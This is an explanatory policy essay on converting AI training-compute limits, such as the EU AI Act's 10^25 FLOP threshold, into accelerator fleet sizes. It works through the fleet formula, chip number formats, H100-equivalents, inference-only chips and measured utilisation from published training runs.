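# Converting training-compute limits into accelerator fleet sizes: research overhead, time windows and utilisation

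## Why a compute limit has to be turned into a number of chips

A training-compute limit is a rule that takes effect once the arithmetic used to train an AI model exceeds a stated total. Depending on the rule, a developer who exceeds the total must report the training run, must hold a licence for it, or has broken the law. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often many billions of them, using large amounts of data. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP.

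Lawmakers chose training compute because more of it tends to give a more capable model, though the link is loose, and because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but warns that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

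The European Union has a limit of this kind in force. Under the AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may legally cross this threshold, but they must then assess and reduce the model's risks unless they can rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the number, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

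Other texts set different thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Drafters of international agreements have mostly wanted lower limits than national lawmakers. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposals to start regulating at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

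### FLOP and FLOP/s

FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine computes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for either.

Limits on training runs usually cap the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), while chips are rated by how many operations they can perform per second (FLOP/s). The relevant chips are accelerators, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are specialised for AI computation. Analysts often express a mixed stock of these chips as a number of NVIDIA H100-equivalents. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and runs faster in lower-precision formats.

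A limit in FLOP can be converted into a number of chips only with a period of time and an assumption about how much of their peak speed the chips will reach. At 40% of peak, a single H100 would take about 8,000 years to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and 8,000 H100s would take about one year.

### Why the chips need a limit too

Normally, only the developer knows how many FLOP a training run has used, and nothing outside the data centre shows when the total passes 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. This makes it hard for an authority to enforce a FLOP limit by policing runs and ignoring the chips.

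The European procedure relies on developers' own estimates. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company estimates its total training compute before the main training run begins. It may use any method, provided that in its best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. If the total exceeds the threshold, or it becomes clear that it will, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission.

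Even an honest developer has to guess to some extent. In *Thomson* (2026), the developers of the Thomson 1 models followed the Commission's method. For the large model, they used measurements from training a smaller one to estimate the share of peak speed that the chips had achieved. For one stage of training, that measurement was 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points. An outsider would have had much less information.

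Regulators can ask companies how much compute they have used. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those requests concerned safety practices and copyright, not compute totals, but a request about compute would also rely on the company's own answer, with a possible fine if that answer was misleading. This is reasonable for a disclosure rule that applies to firms with a business to lose, but it is a weak basis for a treaty ban because the regulator would be relying on information from the party most likely to break the ban.

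Chips are easier to police because they are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the main arguments for verifying agreements through computing hardware. Frontier models need it in huge amounts (training compute has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade), and large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The treaty commentary *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide because of their footprint and the power they draw.

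The supply of accelerators is also concentrated enough to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. An authority with access to those few plants could track each new accelerator from the factory to the building where a customer installs it, and could refuse a transfer before any training took place. If it supervised training runs instead, it could act that early only when developers declared their runs in advance.

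Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis on the principle that wherever enough capacity exists to violate an agreement, that capacity has to be under control. The case for this is strong when the agreement is a prohibition, because auditors can check declared runs but not ones they have never heard of. The only way to rule out undeclared runs is to locate all the hardware that could carry one out. But the principle can't be applied until someone specifies how many chips are enough.

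Counting chips can't replace the limit on training runs, however, because a count measures capacity without showing how the chips are used. Accelerators that can train a model can also spend the year answering customers' questions, which most treaty drafters want to permit. A cap on the size of each cluster can also be evaded. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how a developer could split a run into many smaller tasks that each stay within the cluster cap but together exceed the limit on total compute, and concludes that authorities should use such caps only alongside mechanisms that track total compute over time. For the same reason, the calculation should cover the fleet, meaning all the accelerators one actor can apply to a training programme, at one site or several.

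### The conversion

Developers already report their training compute using a formula that can also be used to calculate fleet size. The Commission's guidelines give it as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the average share of that speed they achieve. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same formula for researchers estimating the compute of somebody else's run. Both sources use the number of chips to calculate FLOP, so finding a fleet size from a compute limit means solving the formula for N.

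A single chip with a peak speed of R operations per second can perform at most R × T operations in T seconds. For an H100 over 90 days (7.776 × 10⁶ seconds), that is about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

No chip runs at peak speed for the whole window, because it has to wait for data from memory or other chips and stands idle when part of the cluster fails. Utilisation, U, is the share of peak speed that turns into useful training computation over the whole window. At 40% utilisation, the H100's contribution over the 90 days drops to R × U × T, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

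A fleet of N such chips contributes N times as much. To find the fleet that just reaches a limit of C, set N × R × U × T equal to C and divide:

N = C / (R × U × T)

This would be the end of it if developers did nothing except final training runs. In fact they run experiments at small scale, abandon attempts that go wrong and try out several recipes before committing to one. The research multiplier, k, is all the compute a programme uses to produce a model, divided by the compute of the final run. It equals 1 when the final run is the whole programme and 3 when the rest of the work takes twice as much again. A fleet that has to do everything within the window must supply k × C, which gives the full formula:

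**N = kC / (R × U × T)**

What belongs in k depends on what the limit already counts. The Commission's guidelines include compute for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, but exclude compute for exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. Under that rule, the exploratory research belongs in k. The compute for synthetic data is already in C, so including it in k would count it twice.

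Now for numbers. The base case is a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, with k = 1, utilisation of 40% and a window of 90 days:

N = 10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,500 H100-equivalents

Raising k to 3 and leaving everything else unchanged gives a fleet of about 97,400 chips. With k = 1 and a year instead of 90 days, the fleet falls to about 8,000. All three fleets correspond to the same limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Every term is either multiplied or divided, so doubling the utilisation halves the fleet, and errors in several terms can compound.

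The fleet size is also proportional to the limit. Under the base-case assumptions, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 3,250 chips, and a limit of 10²³ FLOP to about 32. At 10²¹ FLOP, the lowest proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, a single H100 would reach the limit in 29 days. An authority could still require reports of such runs, but it could not enforce the rule by looking for suspiciously large groups of chips.

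The formula assumes a constant number of identical chips, but real fleets grow and mix chip generations. For mixed fleets, the guidelines use an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. For fleets that change size, they split the run into periods of constant size and add up the results. The same methods work for converting a compute limit into a number of chips.

### Two uses of a fleet figure

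The right number of chips could be 8,000, 32,500 or 97,400, depending on which of two different purposes an authority might want it for.

Suppose a treaty forbids any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors need to know the smallest fleet that could break the limit, so that they can insist on seeing every fleet of that size or larger. The error to fear is a figure that is too high, since a violator could then do the forbidden run with a fleet small enough to escape inspection. Caution therefore means settling each doubtful assumption in the direction that makes the fleet smaller:

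- Low k. A violator may have done the experiments earlier, or copied a recipe that others worked out, and the final run breaks the limit by itself. The floor is k = 1.
- High U. A determined programme can hire good engineers.
- Long T. It may also be patient.

The same reasoning favours crediting each chip with the fastest number format that is usable for training.

Suppose instead that developers may train up to 10²⁶ FLOP under licence, and an official must decide how many chips a licensed company may hold. The relevant fleet is the one a typical developer would need to work up to the limit, with normal trial and error, ordinary engineering and a commercial deadline. If the official sets the number too low, the company could not reach a total that the law allows. A cautious official would therefore assume a high k, a modest U and a short T, the opposite of the cautious choices in the previous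 case.

The gap between the two answers is large even if nobody disputes the chips' speed or utilisation. A developer with k = 3 and a 90-day window needs 97,400 chips, but a single run using that whole fleet for a year would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twelve times the limit. If the same developer were capped at 8,000 chips, the figure for a patient violator, its final run would reach only about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after 90 days of ordinary work, a twelfth of what the licence permits. A quota large enough for legitimate work therefore can't guarantee that nobody exceeds the limit, so inspectors would also have to monitor what the licensed chips are doing.

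Many proposals contain both kinds of rule. Koopmanschap and Barten sort thresholds into strict ones, above which the agreement prohibits the activity, and regulated ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets one of each for training runs. A single licensing scheme may also need two fleet figures. The official deciding who must register should use the lower one, because registration is meant to prevent unregistered fleets that could break the limit. The higher figure is for deciding how much hardware an approved company may keep.

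A longer time window T makes a prohibition more cautious, because it lowers the number of chips that counts as dangerous. If T is long enough, that number falls to one. Well before that point, inspectors would be visiting universities, cloud companies and other owners with no plans to train anything large. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the number of actors able to break an agreement grows. Caution alone sets no upper limit on T, so someone has to choose a value and justify it.

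A fleet figure is therefore hard to judge unless its purpose is stated. The base case combines k = 1, the cautious choice for a prohibition, with a 90-day window, which is closer to the schedule of a developer in a hurry. The resulting figure of 32,500 chips is a convenient reference point, but it would be too high for a treaty that has to catch patient violators and probably too low as a quota for companies that do their own research.

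## Which chips count, and how fast each is taken to be

Manufacturers publish several peak speeds for every chip, so the value of R in the fleet formula depends on which one is chosen. For the standard H100, NVIDIA lists 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit. The base case uses 990 trillion.

### Why one chip has several peak speeds

Part of the spread comes from number formats. A computer stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise, but the multiplication circuits can be smaller and the chip has less data to move, so it can do more multiplications per second. For years, developers trained large models mainly in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16. The H100 added an 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, which takes half the storage of a 16-bit format and doubles the throughput, according to the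 chip's technical introduction by NVIDIA (2022).

Even the more precise version of FP8 is too coarse for some steps of training. It uses one bit for the sign, four for the range and three for the digits, so it can represent only eight distinct values between one power of two and the next. NVIDIA's software therefore chooses between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer.

The other cause is sparsity. If a developer sets enough of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip those multiplications, and its rated speed doubles. Training normally uses "dense" arithmetic, which skips nothing, because the parameters are still changing and nobody yet knows which ones the model can do without. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which includes sparsity. NVIDIA (2024) states in a footnote to the H100 data sheet that such speeds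 are halved without sparsity, which gives the 990 trillion.

An official who copied the larger number into the formula would get 16,200 chips for the base case instead of 32,500. The name "H100" also covers more than one product, including the NVL version, which has a dense 16-bit speed of only about 835 trillion FLOP/s.

### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

The H100's dense 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. With everything else in the base case unchanged, a developer who trains in 8-bit needs half the fleet:

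N = 10²⁶ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 16,200 H100s

In practice the saving is smaller, because some of the work stays in 16-bit. If only four-fifths of the operations run at double speed, the run takes 60% of the original chip-time and the fleet falls to about 19,500. Utilisation may also drop, because memory and network links don't speed up along with the arithmetic.

The saving also depends on the law counting an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If lawmakers counted each 8-bit operation as half, a developer could perform twice as many before reaching 10²⁶, and the fleet would be back at 32,500. Drafters of a ban can avoid allowing those extra operations by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is larger.

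It is hard to tell how much frontier training already runs in 8-bit or 4-bit, because developers of closed models rarely publish the format they used. NVIDIA's chip designs suggest that the company probably doesn't expect its customers to keep training in 16-bit. When NVIDIA introduced Blackwell Ultra, the chip generation before its current one, it presented its 4-bit format, NVFP4, as a way to run finished models cheaply. For the newer Rubin chip, now on sale, it lists a separate 4-bit training speed of 35,000 trillion FLOP/s, almost nine times the chip's 16-bit speed. Between the B200, a Blackwell chip, and Rubin, dense 16-bit speed rose 1.8-fold while 8-bit speed rose 3.9-fold.

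This is evidence about expectations, not about what any laboratory has done. Even so, 8-bit training has had hardware support since the H100, and inspectors enforcing a ban should assume that a violator will use it. The case for assuming 4-bit training is weaker, but it will strengthen if developers report large runs in that format.

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

The base case converts chips to H100-equivalents by their dense 16-bit speed, so a chip that reaches 1,980 trillion FLOP/s on that measure counts as two.

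US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance or TPP. It multiplies a chip's dense peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

In 8-bit, an H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, which is practically the same because multiplying by bit length cancels the speed gained from shorter numbers. Newer chips' scores can differ between formats, and for them the US rule takes the highest.

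Blackwell Ultra, also sold as the B300, shows how much the measures can differ. Shilov, in *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*, gives it a TPP of 60,000. That score comes from its 4-bit speed (15,000 × 4), since its 16-bit speed of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s would yield only 40,000. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s by 16-bit speed but 3.8 by TPP. NVIDIA advertises a 7.5-fold gain, which matches the ratio of the B300's 4-bit speed to the H100's 8-bit speed.

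A treaty that allowed 100,000 "H100-equivalents" without defining them could therefore permit about 40,000, 26,000 or 13,000 B300s, depending on the number format used to compare the chips, so the drafters would have to name the format.

### Converting a fleet into current chips

The equivalent fleet of another chip is the number of H100s multiplied by the H100's speed and divided by the other chip's speed, with both speeds in the same format. In 16-bit, an H100 reaches 990 trillion FLOP/s and a B200 reaches 2,250 trillion, so the base case of 32,500 H100s becomes 32,500 × 990 / 2,250, or about 14,300 B200s.

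For the B200 and B300, NVIDIA gives totals for boards of eight chips. Most of these totals assume sparsity, and for those the dense speed of one chip is a sixteenth of the printed number. For the GB300, a rack of 72 slightly faster B300s, NVIDIA gives totals for the whole rack. It describes some of its Rubin figures as preliminary. The table shows dense speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, each followed by the base-case fleet for a run done entirely in that format.

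| Chip | 16-bit speed | Fleet | 8-bit speed | Fleet | 4-bit speed | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 103,000 | – | – | – | – |
| H100 | 990 | 32,500 | 1,979 | 16,200 | – | – |
| B200 | 2,250 | 14,300 | 4,500 | 7,100 | 9,000 | 3,600 |
| B300 (GB300 rack) | 2,500 | 12,900 | 5,000 | 6,400 | 15,000 | 2,100 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 8,000 | 17,500 | 1,800 | 35,000 | 920 |

The same 10²⁶ FLOP limit corresponds to 32,500 H100s training in 16-bit or 920 Rubin chips training in 4-bit, a 35-fold difference. At 72 chips to a rack, the Rubin chips would fit into 13 racks.

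The 13 racks are an extreme case, since they require every operation to run in 4-bit at 40% of peak. The blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) more cautiously hypothesises that a Rubin rack will be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a GB300 rack on most workloads without special tuning. The ratio of their 16-bit speeds, 1.6, falls within that range. The post treats NVIDIA's claim of a 3.5-fold speedup in training as a special case that depends on the 4-bit format.

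The 16-bit column suits an official setting a licensed company's quota, and the 8-bit column suits an inspector looking for the smallest dangerous fleet. The choice of column changes the answer by a factor of more than four for Rubin, but only two for the H100.

Real installations are already well above these numbers. NVIDIA says it is working on a site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, the site would have about 111,000 H100-equivalents and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days at 40% utilisation.

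### Older chips and gaming cards

The fleet N should include every accelerator that can practically train new models, but no sharp line separates these from other chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several edge cases: older AI chips such as the A100, high-end consumer GPUs such as the RTX 5090, and ordinary processors with powerful AI modules.

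The A100 is the easiest of these chips to decide on, because it can do the same kind of work as an H100 but more slowly, so it belongs in the count at a lower weight. By 16-bit speed, it counts as 0.32 of an H100. This drops to 0.16 when the H100s are training in 8-bit, because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format. Its TPP of 4,992 is just above 4,800, the level at which the bill Shilov reported on would prohibit chip exports.

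Gaming cards are a harder case because people buy them in large numbers for purposes unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s. At that rate, the base-case fleet of 32,500 H100s is equivalent to about 98,000 gaming cards, a purchase someone would probably notice. With a limit of 10²³ FLOP, however, the fleet is only about 32 H100s, or roughly 100 gaming cards. Baker and colleagues point out that an authority trying to account for tens of AI chips would have to make sure nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming GPUs. Partly for this reason, they confine their study to fleets of thousands of high-end chips.

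Their exchange rate is only a rough guide to training because it compares dense operations on 8-bit integers, a format that NVIDIA has largely abandoned in its newest data-centre chips. By this measure, a B300 would count as about a tenth of an H100, even though it trains faster. Gaming cards also tend to have less memory and slower links to one another, so a large group of them would probably achieve a smaller share of its peak speed. So 100 cards are likely to be worth fewer than 33 H100s in a real training run, but still enough that a very low limit would need to cover them.

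An authority also cannot rely on the market a chip is sold into. NVIDIA's DGX Station is a desktop machine built around a version of the GB300 chip, and the company advertises it for large-scale training as well as for running models.

### Inference-only chips

Inference, or running a trained model, passes data through the model from input to output. Training does this too, but then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error (backpropagation) and adjusts the parameters accordingly. If a chip could run inference but not training, treaty drafters could leave it out of the fleet count, and a treaty could halt production of training-capable chips without ending the supply of AI services.

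Many existing chips are better at inference than at training, but that alone doesn't rule out using them for training. NVIDIA designed the H20, a chip it sold to China, with inference in mind. *The H20 Problem*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), nevertheless argued that large deliveries would dramatically increase Chinese firms' ability to develop frontier models. Rubin is also a general-purpose chip. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes it as the workhorse for both training and inference. An owner who uses it only for inference can switch to training at any time.

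One way to make a chip impractical for training is to leave out the operations training needs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that some current inference chips are probably already difficult to train on, because they carry out operations in a fixed order suited to inference and lack the matching operations for backpropagation. They warn that a highly competent adversary could likely repurpose these chips by sending the missing operations to other chips or approximating them. But they think such chips could still be very useful in domestic regulation, where developers are less capable than a hostile state and more inclined to obey the law.

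A chip designed to allow only inference would have to block training methods that nobody has invented yet, including methods designed around that chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing such a chip would take two years or more, with mass production to follow, and concede that it may be impossible.

The alternative is to leave the chip unchanged and restrict its connections. During training, chips must repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections calculated for each parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of 16-bit gradients is 200 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to cross a link of one gigabit per second. A large run repeats this exchange many thousands of times. Text answers take up only a few bytes per word, so the same link could serve a great many users. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one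 another and a very slow link to everything else.

This works only for high limits. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, 128 H100s would take about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 23 days to reach 10²³. Methods of training across distant data centres are improving, and they also reduce how much data the chips have to exchange.

Even chips that can only run inference could contribute to a training programme. Baker and colleagues note that models now generate some of the data used to train other models, and that this may be a growing part of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more broadly that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. The fleet figure has to account for this wherever the limit includes compute spent on synthetic data, as the European one does in some cases. Suppose synthetic data accounts for 30% of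 a 10²⁶ FLOP total and a developer generates all of it on inference-only chips. The remaining work needs about 22,700 training-capable H100s instead of 32,500, so an inspector who compared only the training-capable chips with the higher number would miss the violation.

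## Utilisation: how much of a chip's speed goes into training

The base case assumes 40% utilisation. Meta came close to that with Llama 3 in 2024, but a newer model, Beam, reached only about 13%. At 13%, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of the base case's 32,500.

### Model utilisation and hardware utilisation

Engineers usually report model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, a measure that Google's researchers used for their PaLM model in 2022 and that others then adopted. It divides the operations that the model mathematically requires by the operations that the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time:

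MFU = operations required / (number of chips × peak speed × elapsed time)

The number of operations needed to train a language model is easy to estimate. Each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more in the backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the parameters. The total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

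Hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including repeats. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard some and recalculate them later. According to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), recalculating all of them adds 30–40% to the computing time. The paper's method repeats only the parts that take the least computation. In a test with a GPT-3-sized model on 64 A100s, this gave an MFU of 51.4% and a hardware utilisation of 52.8%.

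Full recalculation widens the gap between the two figures, because each parameter then takes eight operations per token instead of six. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes a video-generating model with a reported MFU of 26%, while counters on the chips measured 34%, which is about the gap expected from full recalculation.

The right utilisation measure for the fleet formula depends on what the limit counts. If it counts only the operations the model requires, U should start from MFU. If it counts every operation performed, a developer who recalculates everything reaches the limit with a quarter fewer chips.

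Monitoring software often displays a third number, "GPU utilisation", which is not useful here. It can stay high while MFU drops, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out, because a chip waiting for data from memory is still counted as busy.

### One run worked through

Beam, a language model from Reflection, is a "mixture of experts" with 501 billion parameters. Each token passes through only 23.4 billion of them, and only these active parameters count in the estimate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the other inputs. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, used 23.8 trillion tokens and took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 chips, working mainly in 16-bit arithmetic.

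The model required:

6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Reflection credits each chip with a dense peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, somewhat less than the 2,500 trillion NVIDIA lists for the GB300 rack. Over 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds, the chips could have performed:

6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 1.89 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Dividing the first number by the second gives a utilisation of 12.8%.

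Reflection's own measurements give a figure close to the direct estimate. MFU averaged 18% while training steps were running, and 77% of the time went into steps that contributed to the finished model, a share engineers call goodput. Multiplying the two gives 13.9%. The direct estimate rises to 13.8% after excluding the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes.

The same multiplication appears in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), which calculates the hardware time a run consumes by dividing the model's operations by MFU times goodput. For a fleet that an authority watches over a whole window, one more factor is needed:

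U = MFU × goodput × share of the window in which the chips are working on the run

Llama 3's training had an MFU of 41% on its largest cluster and a goodput of just over 90%, so U was about 0.41 × 0.90 = 0.37 during the run.

### Where the speed goes

Some of the loss occurs even when a chip never has to wait, so even perfect software could not reach an MFU of 100%. The H100's rated 16-bit speed assumes a clock of 1,830 MHz. When Pedersen and colleagues ran large multiplications continuously, the chip's power and heat management held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz, or 74% of that. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, uses 794.5 trillion FLOP/s as an H100's maximum for matrix multiplication, about 80% of the rated speed.

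Memory and communication take up the next share of a chip's speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 whose links to neighbouring chips NVIDIA had slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication during training instead of calculating (an H100 has 132). Mixture-of-experts models need especially heavy communication because each token has to travel to whichever chips hold the parameters it needs. Small software faults can also slow communication. Reflection shortened each training step by 10% by replacing a routine that was crowding out the communication software.

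Then there is idle time between pipeline stages. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers often divide its layers among groups of chips and pass small batches of data from group to group, as on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first batch arrives, and the first group has to wait at the end. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the ratio of idle time as

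(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of groups, V the number of separate stages each group holds, and M the number of small batches. With 16 groups, one stage each and 32 batches, the ratio is 15/32, or 47%. Giving each group four stages brings it down to 12%. In DeepSeek-V3's training, the chips spent about 2.1 seconds of every 19.9-second step idle for this reason.

Larger fleets tend to use a smaller share of their chips' speed. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s, it kept the amount of data per step the same, so each copy of the model processed half as much, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%.

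Hardware failures reduce utilisation further. The chips in a training run work in lockstep, so a single fault can stop thousands of them. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3 in 54 days, about one every three hours, but kept goodput above 90% because software handled nearly all of them. Reflection had 103 restarts. Training resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes but took about another half hour to return to 90% of full speed, and 19 times the run crashed again before it had recovered. After a round of fixes, goodput rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the steps. Failures used to cause longer delays. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a run that took 57 days instead of about 25 because of them.

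Some chips take no part in the main training run. Reflection kept 8 of the 72 chips in each rack as spares, which did minor work in the meantime. Meta used at most 16,000 chips of a 24,000-chip cluster for Llama 3. An inspector who counts every installed chip should therefore use a lower U than the developer would. For Beam, this lowers U from 12.8% to about 11%. Epoch AI notes that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

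### Measured values

The table gives MFU as a share of 16-bit peak speed, before any deduction for failures, and the speed each chip achieved in trillions of FLOP/s. I've labelled the benchmark tests because a test can avoid problems that a real training run can't. For example, the 1,024-chip test from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) forced tokens to spread evenly across the chips.

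| Training run | Chips | Number format | MFU | Speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-sized model (test, 2022) | 64 A100s | 16-bit | 51% | 160 |
| 530-billion-parameter model (test, 2022) | 2,240 A100s | 16-bit | 54% | 169 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 41% | 400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | mostly 8-bit | 39% | 385 |
| *Deep Ignorance* models (2025) | 128 H100s | 16-bit | 56% | 558 |
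| DeepSeek-V3 (test, 2026) | 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | 37% | 368 |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | 18% | 405 |

Older runs fall in the same broad range. Epoch AI lists utilisation of 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and suggests assuming 30% for a large language model when no better estimate is available.

Beam's result is a problem for converting fleets by peak speed. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, but each one in this run delivered only about as much training as an H100 did for Llama 3. Beam's sparse design and Reflection's software are more likely causes than the chip itself, because in the Megatron Core tests the GB200 and GB300 processed about three times as many tokens per second as the H100 on the same models.

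Ordinary training jobs achieve lower utilisation than most of the runs that developers publish papers about. Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s at one commercial cluster. In a separate two-week review of NVIDIA's internal clusters, the average was about 20%, below the 35–50% that the company's engineers consider healthy.

Reported values can also be wrong. Software reported an MFU of 54% for one of NVIDIA's jobs, but the counters on the chips showed 26%. The software had overestimated how many operations the model needed, and after a correction it reported 18%. MFU also depends on which operations are counted. DeepSeek-V3's is 39%, or 44% if one includes attention calculations that the model doesn't strictly need. An inspector with access to the chips' counters could check a developer's claim without knowing the model's design, though the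 counters include recalculated operations.

### The number format behind a percentage

An H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a chip working at 50% of its 8-bit peak performs as many operations per second as one at 100% of its 16-bit peak. A utilisation figure given without its number format can therefore be off by a factor of two, or more on newer chips.

DeepSeek did most of DeepSeek-V3's training operations in 8-bit but measured MFU against the 16-bit peak. The resulting 39% is equivalent to about 19% of the 8-bit peak. An official who multiplied 39% by the 8-bit peak speed would overestimate each chip's achieved speed by a factor of two and calculate a fleet half the proper size.

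During a run on 6,144 GB200s described by Pedersen and colleagues, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit alone. Each chip did about as many operations per second as before, but the reported MFU rose because it was measured against a lower peak speed.

This evidence weakens the case for halving the fleet size when a developer trains in 8-bit. The base-case figure of 16,200 H100s assumes that each chip achieves 40% of its 8-bit peak, or about 790 trillion FLOP/s. The two 8-bit runs in the table achieved 385 and 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At those speeds, the base case would require 33,000 to 35,000 chips, about the same as in 16-bit. Better software may close some of that gap, so a very cautious inspector could still use 16,200, although these runs don't support that figure.

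Drafters could avoid the problem by stating the achieved speed per chip in FLOP/s, which is R × U, instead of a utilisation percentage. Otherwise the percentage has to match the unit used to count the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, so a Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100s, compared with only 4 by 16-bit speed. Utilisation for a fleet counted in Epoch AI's unit therefore has to be measured against the 8-bit peak.

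### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as fixing software, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Generating the attempts makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic capacity because the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the active parameters from memory and does only about two operations with each one, so its arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time. Generating many attempts at once helps, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for several attempts.

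Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks of this training. Around four-fifths of the chips generated text and the rest updated the model, a ratio of between 3.9 and 5.4 to one.

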